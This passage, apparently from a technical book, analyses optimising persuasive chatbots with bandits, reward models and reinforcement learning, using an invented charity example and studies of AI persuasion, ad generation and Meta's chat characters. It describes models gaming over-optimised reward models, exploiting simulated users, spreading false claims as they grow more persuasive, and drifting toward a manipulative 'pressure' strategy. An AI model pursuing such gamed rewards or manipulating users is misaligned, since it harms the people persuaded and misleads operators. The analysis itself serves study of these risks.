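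Commercial models gained less, with no detectable effect in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and a gain of 0.80 points in the third. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which would mean a small s in the formula above. Their reward model also compared only replies that followed the same strategy. Replies from different strategies would have varied more, so these gains may understate what the method can do.

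The strategy of using facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Appealing to moral values did worse than the basic instruction, as did drawing out people's views first. The advantage of using facts and evidence varied between models, so it may be larger or smaller for newer ones.

The researchers attribute much of this pattern to the number of checkable factual claims. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more attitude change. The number of claims explains less of the reward model's effect. With the reward model, the open models made 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at the same rate would account for about 0.35 points, or 15%, of the 2.32-point gain. Unless an additional claim has a much larger effect within a strategy than between strategies, the reward model was mostly selecting for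 something else, such as more relevant or better-worded arguments.

Personalisation added at most 1 point, whichever method the researchers used. They tried giving the model a person's initial rating and explanation, training it on conversations with personal details, and giving these details to the reward model. The details included age, gender, education, party and ideology. A contextual bandit would probably gain little from knowing such things about its users when making political arguments of this kind, although the experiments didn't test whether different people respond best to different strategies.

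One month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. This is consistent with the follow-up to the June 2026 experiments, which found that a smaller share remained after 5 to 10 months.

### False claims as a by-product

More persuasive versions of the models also made less accurate claims. The researchers had a language model with web search check 466,769 claims, and its accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate with the facts strategy and 78% with the others. Choosing replies with the reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the open models.

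Two findings suggest that the falsehoods were a by-product of whatever made the models more persuasive, rather than the cause. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points but persuasion didn't increase (the estimate was 0.73 points lower, which could be chance). Across all the experimental conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

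The first finding is a weak test because the instruction changed accuracy so little, and the second is a correlation, but together they make it unlikely that falsehood was the main cause of the gains. The training that imitated successful conversations also supports this conclusion, since it raised accuracy by 4.9 points without making the models less persuasive.

Whatever the reason for the false claims, people heard more of them from the most persuasive combinations of model, strategy and training. The researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with these combinations. They moved people by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while the average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 6.6 false claims per conversation,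 compared with 0.9 in the average conversation.

This complicates the definition of the charity's information strategy. An instruction to give facts sounds like persuasion, but users are much less able to inspect and reject claims if a third of them are wrong and they arrive faster than anyone could check them. If the falsehoods are a by-product, though, an operator could penalise them without giving up much persuasion.

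### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for change

Unlike best-of-k, reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to change the language model itself. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Training then aims to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β × ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where x is the conversation so far, y is the reply and r is the predicted reward. The trained model writes the reply with probability π(y | x), and the starting model would have written it with probability π₀(y | x). Averaged over the trained model's replies, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure of difference that also appears in the Lai-Robbins bound. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

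If training could find the exact optimum, the trained model would write each reply with a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β)

Replies with high predicted rewards gain probability, and they gain more when β is small. A reply that the starting model would never write keeps a probability of zero. The continuous replicator equation reaches the same distribution after a time of 1/β if the initial shares are the starting model's probabilities and the fitness of each reply is its predicted reward.

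Meta used this method to train AdLlama, a language model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. Jiang and colleagues based the reward on the click predictions described above, and subtracted a second penalty for length because the model tended to write too much. For ten weeks from February 2024, they gave AdLlama to about half of 34,849 American advertisers. The rest got a model trained only to imitate good advertisements.

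Advertisers with AdLlama received 6.7% more clicks per view, which raised the click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the improvement is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Even a reward model with an accuracy of only 57% was good enough to produce a measurable gain, because a slight preference for better texts adds up when training applies it to millions of examples.

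The researchers acknowledge that advertisers ultimately want purchases, and that clicks are a proxy reward. They used clicks because purchases are rare, which makes the purchase rate much noisier. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of people who click go on to buy. The formula for comparing two donation rates gives about 121,000 views per version to detect an increase in the click rate from 3.1% to 3.3%, and about 2.5 million to detect the same relative increase in purchases. Using clicks is understandable, but the experiment doesn't establish that AdLlama increased purchases.

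The AdLlama test also measured the effect of the whole tool, not just the writing. Advertisers chose which suggestions to run, and those with AdLlama ran 18.5% more ad versions. Since Meta's delivery system tends to show the versions that perform best, some of the extra clicks may have come from giving it more versions to choose from.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model is most reliable on replies like the ones it learned from, but training moves the language model away from those replies. *Over-optimisation* happens when the predicted reward keeps rising after the true reward has stopped rising or begun to fall.

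Suppose the charity's starting model uses information in 49.5% of conversations, story in 49.5%, and pressure in 1%. The reward model correctly predicts donation rates of 10.8% for information and 9.0% for story. But it was trained on very few pressure conversations, and it predicts a rate of 13% for them when the true rate is 8.4%. The table applies the formula for the exact optimum to these invented numbers, with β in percentage points.

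| Penalty (β) | Information | Story | Pressure | Predicted donation rate | True donation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1.0% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 68.2% | 27.7% | 4.1% | 10.4% | 10.2% |
| 1 | 74.2% | 12.3% | 13.5% | 10.9% | 10.3% |
| 0.5 | 37.4% | 1.0% | 61.6% | 12.1% | 9.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 13.0% | 8.4% |

With a strong penalty, the model mainly shifts from telling stories to giving information, and donations rise. As the penalty weakens, the model increasingly uses the strategy that the reward model overrates, until it raises less money than it did at the start. The predicted donation rate rises steadily throughout, so a developer who watched only that rate would miss the decline.

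Best-of-k can send a reply at most k times as often as the language model would have written it. With 12 candidates, the charity would use pressure in at most 12% of conversations, and its true donation rate would be about 10.5%. This limit is weak when k is large. With 100 candidates, pressure would appear in 63% of conversations and the true rate would fall to 9.3%.

Jiang and colleagues saw over-optimisation while training AdLlama. The predicted reward kept increasing, but after a certain number of steps the model began to write irrelevant or repetitive text. To deal with this, they saved versions of the model during training and chose among them using human raters and a second reward model trained on different data. A second reward model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and two models trained on the same kind of clicks will share some mistakes.

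Meta's chat characters are a clearer case, because real users revealed the failure. After launching the characters publicly in July 2024, Nie and colleagues released eight more versions by April 2025 and compared each with its predecessor in a seven-day test on randomly chosen users. They tracked *breadth*, how regularly users were active, and *depth*, the average activity among users who were active at all. Seven of the eight versions raised both. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

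Version 12 was the exception. On conversations from ordinary users, the reward model rated its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. In the live test, breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%.

The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard against a reward model fitted to one kind of conversation. They now aim for a preference rate of about 60%, keep it below 65%, and treat a large gap between the two sets of conversations as a warning. The next three versions improved engagement again. The 65% limit is a rule of thumb based on a handful of releases, one of which failed, so there is little reason to expect it to work for another product.

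Meta's method makes over-optimisation less likely in two other ways. After each release, the researchers collect new conversations and retrain the reward model, so it learns from replies that the latest version wrote. In the charity's case, a round with more pressure conversations would soon have corrected the 13% prediction. The researchers also monitor superficial features such as length and emoji, in case the reward model is favouring those instead of better replies.

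Meta's conversations came from live users, but the main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. The researchers also built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or write feedback. They found these signals noisy and kept only two, continuing and thumbs up, which they used to select example replies for the model to imitate. They describe the use of user signals in reinforcement learning as an open question.

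A live test can detect over-optimisation only in what it measures. Version 12 failed on engagement, which Meta was tracking. If a version had raised engagement by making users more dependent or less well informed, it would have passed the same test. The depth measure has another weakness, since a version could raise the average by driving away casual users.

### Training on simulated users

A reward model needs many conversations with people, which are expensive, so some researchers let a language model play the user. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) used simulated users who were asked to donate to Save the Children. The system chose among 27 strategies and took its sentences from the *Persuasion for Good* dialogues. Reward models trained on dialogues rewarded it for the user's agreement (weight 0.4)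 and the amount donated (0.4), and penalised it if the user agreed and then backed out (0.2).

The penalty made simulated donors change their minds less often and slightly increased their donations. It addresses a real problem, since some people in the original dialogues promised money and didn't give it, but a simulated donor has no money to lose. In one example from the paper, the simulated donor starts acting as the fundraiser. When the persuader asks how much it would like to give, it asks whether $2 would feel comfortable and explains how many children that would feed.

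Other studies measure persuasion less directly. In *AI-Salesman*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a model for sales calls. They rewarded replies that resembled a human expert's and reasoning that led to the expert's reply, then had GPT-4 score the results from 1 to 10. The trained model scored higher than the original on all six sales skills, such as handling objections, but GPT-4's ratings may not match what makes customers buy. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* reports that reinforcement learning made even small models much more persuasive in test environments built from records of people persuading one another.

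Experiments with simulated users can show that a training method increases the chosen reward. They can also reveal harmful behaviour without subjecting anyone to it, as when Williams and colleagues used simulated feedback to study manipulation. They can't show how often real people would donate, how many would close the window, or which strategy would work best on them. A simulated user is in effect another reward model, so training against it risks the same over-optimisation. The system may learn to exploit the simulator's habits, such as agreeing too readily, and more simulated conversations would only reinforce what it has learned about those habits.

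## Changes in the user population between rounds

So far the charity's users have behaved the same way in every round. Real users change, often for reasons that have nothing to do with the chatbot. *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) lists seasons, new markets or customer demographics, and changes to the product. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) adds news, social influence and cultural trends. A system can also change its own users, for example by sending a message so often that it stops working, but this section covers only changes that come from outside the system.

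### A changed mix of users and changed reactions

A strategy's average reward depends on how large each group of users is and how each group reacts, so a change in either can cause drift. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the charity starts recruiting through a new channel and group 1 falls from 80% of users to 50%, while each group reacts as before.

| Share of group 1 | Information | Story | Pressure |
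|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10.8% | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| 66.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 12.0% |

Pressure goes from the worst strategy to the best. If s is the share of group 1, the two strategies earn the same when

6% + 6% × s = 18% − 12% × s

which gives s = 2/3. Story stays at 9% throughout because both groups like it equally well.

Reactions can also change while the mix stays the same. If a newspaper reported that the charity had exaggerated its results, the share of group 1 who donate after an information chat might fall from 12% to 9.75%. Information's average would then be 0.8 × 9.75% + 0.2 × 6% = 9.0%, the same as after the change of mix. But pressure would still average 8.4%, so switching to it would be a mistake. An operator who sees only that information has dropped from 10.8% to 9.0% can't tell whether the mix or the reactions changed.

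The distinction matters because a changed mix may be correctable without any new conversations. If the system had recorded each user's group, it could multiply the old rates by the new shares, which is how the table above was made. Equivalently, it could give each old conversation a weight:

weight = new share of the user's group / old share of the user's group

Conversations with group 1 get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and those with group 2 get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. This weighting adds noise because a few conversations now have a large effect on the result. A thousand conversations weighted this way are about as informative as 640 ordinary ones. If group 2 had made up only 2% of the old users, a thousand weighted conversations would be about as informative as 78 ordinary ones.

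Reweighting can't correct for changed reactions, because the old conversations record how people used to respond. It also fails if the system can't identify the groups well enough. Suppose, as in the earlier example of targeting, that the chatbot guesses each user's group from clues and is right 80% of the time. It places 32% of users in group 2 before the change and 50% after. Reweighting by these guesses gives estimates of 10.3% for information and 9.4% for pressure, so the system would still choose information. The correction covers only about a quarter of the true change, because the share of users placed in group 2 who actually belong there also rises, from 50% to 80%.

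The weights that researchers commonly use in bandit experiments correct for uneven testing of the options, but not for a change in who takes part. For example, when Athey and colleagues learned their rule for choosing charities, they adjusted for how likely the algorithm had been to show each charity to each person. They recruited participants for one pilot study through Amazon Mechanical Turk in March 2020 and for another through Lucid, a different survey platform, in August 2021. The Salvation Army did well in both pilots, as one would expect of an option with broad appeal, such as the story strategy in the table. But comparing two pilots 17 months apart can't separate the effect of the platform from the effect of time.

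### How a bandit can miss the reversal

A purely greedy learner always uses the strategy with the highest running average. Suppose its estimates are accurate when group 1 falls to 50% of users. Information's running average falls from 10.8% towards 9.0% but stays above pressure's old estimate of 8.4%, so the learner never tries pressure again and never updates that estimate. If information's average dipped below 9.0% by chance, the learner would switch to story, which also has a 9.0% donation rate. For as long as it runs, the learner gets 30 fewer donations per 1,000 conversations than it would by using pressure.

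Epsilon-greedy does recover, because it keeps making random picks. But it averages over its whole history, so old conversations outweigh new ones for a long time. If N₀ is the number of conversations before the change and N the number since, pressure overtakes information when

(8.4 N₀ + 12 N) / (N₀ + N) = (10.8 N₀ + 9 N) / (N₀ + N)

which gives N = 0.8 N₀. After 10,000 conversations under the old mix, the system needs another 8,000 to change its mind. A system that had been running for a year would need almost ten months. The longer a bandit has been right, the longer it takes to find out that it no longer is.

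*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) simulated a similar problem over 10,000 rounds. One option succeeded half of the time throughout. Another succeeded 40% of the time, rose to 90% after round 3,000, and fell back to 40% after round 5,000. A standard UCB algorithm found the improvement quickly, because it had tried that option too rarely to rule it out, but it was very slow to abandon the option after the success rate fell. On averages alone, an option that has been tried for 2,000 rounds at 90% needs another 8,000 rounds at 40% before its average drops to 50%, the other option's success rate.

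### Ways of forgetting

One remedy is to give old rewards less influence. *Discounting* multiplies the weight of every past reward at each step by γ, a number slightly below 1, so a reward k steps old has a weight of γᵏ. A *sliding window* uses only the latest rewards, up to a fixed number. *Restarting* discards all past rewards at set intervals. In a UCB algorithm, these methods also bring neglected strategies back into use, because a strategy's exploration bonus grows as its old tests lose weight.

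All of these methods react faster by using less data, which makes their estimates noisier. The table shows the trade-off for a sliding window, assuming the charity tests its strategies equally often. The middle columns give the chance that a full window ranks the strategies wrongly while group 1 still makes up 80% of users. The last column gives the average delay before pressure overtakes information after group 1's share falls to 50%.

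| Window (conversations per strategy) | Story wrongly ahead of information | Pressure wrongly ahead of information | Delay (conversations per strategy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 27% | 21% | 89 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 3% | 444 |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | Almost never | 2,222 |

Discounting with γ = 0.998 for each conversation that uses a strategy gives estimates about as noisy as a window of 1,000, but pressure overtakes after about 290 conversations per strategy instead of 444. However, old rewards never quite disappear under discounting, while a window contains none once it has turned over. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* by Wei and Srivastava (2021) shows that discounting, windows and periodic restarts all achieve the best possible worst-case growth rate of regret, so the choice between them depends on smaller differences. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed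 Bandit* (2015) reports that the window did slightly better than discounting in Garivier and Moulines's simulations.

Choosing the length of the memory is harder than choosing the method. Garivier and Moulines recommend a window of

2 √(T ln T / number of changes)

when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For 100,000 conversations and one change, this is about 2,100 conversations, or 700 per strategy. At that length, story would still look better than information about 13% of the time under the old mix. The formula is right about how the window should grow with T, but it ignores how far apart the strategies are, and the charity's are very close. It also requires the operator to know in advance how many changes will come. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) avoids this by using a second bandit to choose the window while the first one runs. In its simulations, where the amount of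 change was unknown, this had much lower regret than a sliding window alone.

*Change detection* keeps all the data until recent rewards differ from earlier ones by too much to attribute to chance, then discards the old data. The main drawback when the population is stable is an occasional false alarm. After a real change, the system keeps using the old data until it has collected enough new rewards to detect the difference.

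How quickly the system can detect the change depends on which signal it monitors. With the same error rates as in the earlier sample-size formula, and an exact record of past performance, it needs about 2,200 information conversations to detect information's fall from 10.8% to 9.0%. It needs only about 515 pressure conversations to detect pressure's rise from 8.4% to 12%, because that change is larger. But an epsilon-greedy system with ε = 0.1 uses pressure in one conversation out of 30, so collecting that many takes more than 15,000 conversations in total. The system can detect the change much sooner by monitoring its guesses about users' groups, since about 55 users are enough to detect a rise from 32% to 50% in the share placed in group 2. These estimates assume a single check, and a system that checks constantly needs more data to avoid false alarms.

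An operator can detect a change in the mix of users far more quickly from who is arriving than from who is donating, but arrivals don't show a change in how users react. If group 2 became more responsive to pressure, the mix of users and the rewards for information would both look the same. The operator could detect the change only from further conversations that used pressure.

Sahu and Wells studied how much testing it takes to keep every estimate up to date. Even when the same strategy is always best, an operator who wants to know how much worse the others currently are must keep using them. Halving the width of the confidence intervals takes four times as many tests if the rewards are fixed, but can take eight times as many if they drift steadily, because the operator must run the tests within a shorter period. The narrowest intervals in their main simulation were 20 percentage points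 wide, so tracking differences of 2 or 3 points between donation rates would take an extremely large number of tests. In the charity's case, the testing also burdens users, since the only way to measure how well pressure currently works is to keep pressuring people.

Another drawback of better tracking is that the charity's chatbot would sooner adopt pressure, which counts as manipulation. It would do so after about 90 conversations per strategy with a window of 200, and after about 2,200 with a window of 5,000. The short window has lower regret after the change because every conversation without pressure counts as a loss. The 30 donations per 1,000 conversations that a slow learner loses are all donations that pressure would have won. But pressure would also halve the donation rate in group 1, which makes up half of users.

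### What any algorithm can promise

When the population is fixed, the best algorithms test weak strategies less and less often, so that regret grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of conversations. A bandit that matched the Lai-Robbins bound would use pressure in about one conversation in 320 after 100,000 conversations, and about one in 3,200 after a million. If pressure became the best strategy between two of these tests, the bandit could not detect the change before the second test.

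Garivier and Moulines turned this into a theorem. For any algorithm, under some mild conditions, there is a possible change in the rewards for which

regret with the change ≥ constant × T / regret without the change

An algorithm whose regret is about ln T when nothing changes can suffer regret of about T/ln T when something does. The two kinds of regret trade off against each other, so for any algorithm at least one of them must be of order √T or more.

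Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, considered rewards that can change any number of times, in jumps or gradually, as long as the total amount of change is limited. At each step they take the largest change in any strategy's average reward, and they add these up:

V = sum over all steps of the largest change in any strategy's average reward

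When group 1 falls from 80% to 50%, information changes by 1.8 points, story by 0 and pressure by 3.6. The switch therefore adds 0.036 to V. With K strategies, they proved that the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least

constant × (K V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

The exponents come from dividing the conversations into blocks of length B. In each block, one randomly chosen strategy is better than the rest by about 1/√B. This gap is too small to detect reliably within B conversations, so any algorithm loses about B × 1/√B = √B per block, or T/√B over all T/B blocks. Shorter blocks increase the total loss but require more change, about 1/√B per block and T/B^(3/2) altogether. Setting this total change equal to V gives B = (T/V)^(2/3) and a total loss of V^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

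An algorithm that restarts at the right intervals comes close to this limit. The one in the paper, Rexp3, clears its memory after every

(K ln K)^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3)

conversations. If the charity's mix of users swung between the two states ten times in 100,000 conversations, V would be 0.36 and the algorithm would restart about every 6,300 conversations. Between restarts it uses a standard method, Exp3, which assumes nothing about how rewards arise and always keeps some random picks.

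In the long run, regret differs greatly between a changing population and a fixed one. Going from 100,000 conversations to a million raises ln T by a fifth, √T about threefold and T^(2/3) almost fivefold. These figures assume V stays the same. If every year brings as much change as the last, V grows in proportion to T, and so does regret. The charity would then keep losing the same number of donations per 1,000 conversations however long it ran the system.

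This worst-case result is of little use for judging a single change. The theorem requires V to be at least 1/K, which is a third for three strategies, so the charity's mix would have to shift about ten times before the bound applied. Real drift is also unlikely to be as hard to handle as the blocks in the proof. Seasons repeat, for example, so a system given the date can treat it as context instead of discarding what it learned last December.

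### Evolutionary search when the best strategy changes

In the earlier replicator example, after ten generations under the old user mix, information was used in 80.5% of conversations, story in 13.0% and pressure in 6.5%. Suppose group 1 then falls to 50% of users. Pressure now scores 12% and the other two strategies score 9%, so the ratio of pressure's share to their combined share grows by a factor of 12/9 = 1.33 each generation.

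| Generations after the change | Information | Story | Pressure | Average donation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.5% | 13.0% | 6.5% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 66.5% | 10.7% | 22.7% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 38.5% | 6.2% | 55.3% | 10.7% |
| 20 | 3.7% | 0.6% | 95.7% | 11.9% |

Pressure becomes the majority strategy in the tenth generation. If the search had run for 20 generations before the change, pressure would have started from a share of 0.6% and needed 18 generations to reach a majority. As with epsilon-greedy, a longer run with the old mix of users delays the response to the change.

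In a real search, one unlucky test could already have removed a strategy this rare, and pressure would then return only through mutation. If the system wrote ten new prompts per generation and each had a 1% chance of using guilt and urgency, such a prompt would take about ten generations to appear, on average. It would have a good chance of surviving, because with 200 conversations, a prompt that earns 12% finishes in the top half of a population that earns 9% about nine times in ten. The strategy could then spread faster than the replicator equation suggests, because keeping the top half and writing one new version of each survivor can double a strategy's share every generation.

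A generation that tests 20 prompts with 200 conversations each needs 4,000 conversations, which takes eight days if the charity holds 500 a day. Ten generations take almost three months. If the user mix changed only for a four-week holiday season, pressure's share under the replicator equation would rise to between 14% and 18% and then start to fall, so slow tracking would benefit users in this case.

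Theorists have studied how fast a target can change before an evolutionary algorithm can no longer track it. The usual test case is a string of n zeros and ones whose fitness is the number of symbols that match a hidden target. *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020) describes Stefan Droste's result for an algorithm that keeps a single candidate string. At each step, one random symbol of the target changes with probability p. The algorithm finds the exact target in a reasonable time only if p is at most of order (log n)/n. For strings of 100 symbols, this is about one change every 20 steps, ignoring the constant factor.

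This is because improvements become rare near the target. When only a few symbols are wrong, most mutations spoil a correct one, so the target can change faster than the algorithm repairs the differences. The number of wrong symbols then fluctuates around a low level without reaching zero. *The (1+1)-EA in Dynamic Environments* (Hasebe, Lengler and Ravi, 2026) cites later work showing that the algorithm stays close to the target even at higher rates of change. Staying close is probably enough for a charity, which needs a good prompt rather than the best possible one.

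Staying close to a moving optimum is harder when fitness scores don't show which direction to go. In *Populations can be essential in tracking dynamic optima*, Dang, Jansen and Lehre (2016) studied a target region that jumps from time to time. Every string inside the region scores 1 and every string outside scores 0. An algorithm with one candidate drifts within the region because all the scores there are equal, and a jump can leave it outside, where the scores don't show the way back. A large enough population has members in different parts of the region, so after a jump some are still inside or one mutation away. However, a very large population takes so long to score that the region may move again before the generation is complete. For the charity, adding prompts helps protect against a change of users but also makes each generation take longer than eight days.

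Hasebe and colleagues examined a case in which the best string never changes but the weight given to each symbol does. In one version, the weights are so unequal that whichever altered symbol has the highest weight that round decides whether the mutation survives. A mutation can therefore survive by improving one symbol even if it spoils two others. If mutations alter fewer than about 1.59 symbols on average, the algorithm still finds the best string quickly. Above this threshold, the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the string. With an average of three altered symbols, the search gets stuck when about 73% of the symbols are correct. If the weights vary less sharply, the threshold is about 2.77.

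Prompts aren't strings of symbols, so these numbers don't carry over. But a language model that rewrites a whole prompt changes many features at once, and a rewrite that suits this week's users may damage features that matter to next week's. The result is a reason to prefer smaller edits when users change often.

Drift also reverses the advice about noise, supported by Antipov and Doerr's proof, to keep a candidate's first score and never measure it again. If users change, a prompt that scored 14% last Christmas could hold its place for years because of a score it would no longer get. Retesting the survivors in every generation prevents this but requires more conversations.

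### Preferences that change over time

A reward model can become outdated in the same way. If it learned from the old mix of users, it would still predict a donation rate of 10.8% for the information strategy after the true rate had fallen to 9.0%. Further training a chatbot against this model, or simulating more conversations with it, would not reveal the error.

Son and colleagues adapted preference learning to this problem. They start from direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a language model on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. The standard version treats a comparison from three years ago like one from yesterday, so a change in preferences looks like random disagreement between raters. Their version multiplies each comparison's contribution to the loss by

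γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present, t is when the rater made the comparison, and γ is between 0 and 1. This is the discounting that bandits use, applied to a fixed set of past data.

Suppose a company has collected the same number of comparisons each month for a year. Raters preferred reply A to reply B 60% of the time in the first nine months, but only 40% of the time in the last three. With equal weights, A wins 55% of comparisons. With γ = 0.7 per month, A's weighted share falls to 47%, and the model correctly ranks B higher. But the weighted data is only as informative as about five and a half months of equally weighted comparisons.

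In tests with simulated drift, this method did much better than versions that ignored time, and it did about as well as those versions when preferences stayed the same. Son and colleagues simulated the drift by switching between two reward models, or between the opinions of different groups of people, when labelling the data. The tests show that the method works when preferences change in the assumed way, but not how quickly real preferences change or which value of γ would suit them. Discounting also treats a change in the mix of users the same way as a change in how users react. If the company had only gained users of a different kind, its old comparisons would still be valid for the users they came from, and reweighting them to match the new mix would waste less data than discounting them.

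### Measured drift

There seem to be no published measurements of how the rewards of conversation strategies drift in a live chatbot. The closest evidence comes from older data on phone messages and news articles, which Sahu and Wells reanalysed in October 2026.

The messages come from HeartSteps, a 42-day study of suggestions to be physically active. Five times a day, software decided at random whether to send an available participant a suggestion, and a tracker counted the person's steps over the next half hour. Across 6,061 of these occasions, a suggestion raised steps by roughly 14% on average, although the confidence interval just includes zero. In a straight-line fit, the increase fell from about 66% on the first day to zero after about four weeks.

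This decline follows how many days a person had spent in the study, so people were probably growing used to the messages, a change the system caused. According to the same fit, a suggestion raises steps by about 57% for people in the middle of their first week, compared with about 13% for people who joined three weeks ago. An outside change, such as a recruitment drive that brought in many new users, would therefore make the messages look far more effective even if nobody's reactions had changed. An operator could correct for this by reweighting, because the system has each user's join date.

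Sahu and Wells also used the HeartSteps data to build a simulation in which they knew the true effect on each day, then estimated the current effect from windows of different lengths. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 94.6% of the time with a one-day window, 94.0% with seven days and 86.1% with fourteen. A one-day window is hardly practical because its intervals are nearly four times as wide as those from fourteen days. A week seems a reasonable compromise for these messages, but there is no reason to expect the same window to suit a fundraising chatbot.

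The news data record clicks on Yahoo's front page, which showed articles at random. Sahu and Wells followed five articles over 18 periods, and the most-clicked article changed 11 times. Some of these changes may be noise, because Sahu and Wells calculated click rates separately for each period. News also goes out of date unusually quickly, so a charity's conversation strategies are likely to drift more slowly.

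Health programmes that run bandits on real people mostly handle drift with simpler methods. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) notes that recently deployed systems use Thompson sampling with hand-made context features, such as how many messages a person has received lately, and don't model how people change. This works for changes the designers anticipated, but a new recruitment channel or a news story would affect the rewards without appearing in any of those features.

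## Changes in users caused by the system itself

A conversation strategy can change its users, and so change the rewards it earns later. Users may tire of the strategy, stop using the chatbot, or come to want different things. Unlike drift from outside causes, these changes depend on what the system chooses, so different policies end up with different users.

### People tire of a strategy

*Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) models fatigue mainly by assuming that a strategy's average reward never rises with use and may fall. If every strategy's current average were known, the best policy would be to use the strategy with the highest average at each step. This usually means switching between strategies.

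Suppose that each time a user hears a strategy, that strategy's chance of winning a donation from them falls by a tenth. (All numbers for the charity are again invented.) Over six conversations, the best sequence is information, information, story, information, pressure, story. It yields about 0.55 donations per user, compared with 0.51 for information six times. Fatigue can therefore lead the optimiser to use pressure, even though it is the least effective strategy for new users.

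A real system has to estimate the averages. The algorithm by Levine and colleagues compares the latest rewards from each strategy, however long ago it collected them, and uses the strategy that did best. Its worst-case regret grows roughly like T^(2/3). *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) later reduced this growth to about √T, as in a standard bandit.

Methods designed for outside drift do badly when the system itself causes the change. In one simulation, the first option always earned 0.5 on average, while the second earned 1 for its first 7,500 uses and 0.4 after that. The algorithm by Levine and colleagues had lower regret than discounted and sliding-window versions of UCB in all 100 runs. Those versions keep returning to the second option as its old rewards lose weight, but in this model its reward never recovers, even if the option goes unused for a while. People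 do recover from boredom, so a real chatbot might be right to try an old strategy again.

*A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) uses the same method whether an option's reward falls with use or over time. But it also shows that any algorithm can fail when one option's reward falls with use and another's falls over time, because the system can't predict which rewards will fall.

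### People leave

Suppose the charity has 80 users in group 1 and 20 in group 2, and each user has one conversation per round. In every round of pressure, 10% of group 1 leave for good. Nobody else leaves and no new users arrive.

| Rounds of pressure so far | Users left in group 1 | Donation rate with information | Donation rate with pressure | Donations per round with pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
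| 0 | 80 | 10.8% | 8.4% | 8.4 |
| 3 | 58 | 10.5% | 9.1% | 7.1 |
| 6 | 43 | 10.1% | 9.8% | 6.2 |
| 7 | 38 | 9.9% | 10.1% | 5.9 |
| 10 | 28 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 5.3 |

After seven rounds, pressure has become the best strategy for the 58 people who remain. Its donation rate has risen from 8.4% to 10.1%, but donations per round have fallen from 8.4 to 5.9. The rate has risen only because the people least likely to donate under pressure have left. Those who remain respond exactly as before, so the chatbot has not become more persuasive.

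Regret per conversation also fails to show the damage. It compares pressure with the best strategy for the current users, which is now pressure, so regret is zero. If the charity had given information from the start, it would still be collecting 10.8 donations per round. In the next round, pressure would bring in 5.9 donations and information 5.8, but pressure would also drive away another 10% of group 1, so information would raise more money over two rounds or more.

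An operator could detect the loss by dividing donations by the number of people who started. This rate falls from 8.4% to 5.9%. If more than four new group 1 users arrived per round, group 1 would stay above 40 people and pressure would never overtake information, but the charity would still lose donations.

*Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies a general version of this problem. In its model, each user has a hidden type and may leave after any recommendation they don't click on. In one example, everyone who doesn't click leaves immediately, and the click rates are as follows.

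| | Type x (40% of users) | Type y (60% of users) |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 50% | 28% |
| Category 2 | 40% | 39% |

Always showing category 2 gets more clicks per user than always showing category 1 (0.650 against 0.633), but the best policy starts with category 2 and switches to category 1 at about the seventh recommendation. By then, type x users make up about 44% of those who remain, because they click on category 2 slightly more often than other users.

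A bandit that only compares fixed categories can never find this policy, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of users. In this example it loses only one or two clicks per 100,000 users, because fewer than one in 200 stays that long. Ben-Porat and colleagues solve the problem by treating a plan for a user's whole stay as one option and the total clicks before departure as its reward. With two types of user and two categories, regret then grows roughly with the square root of the number of users.

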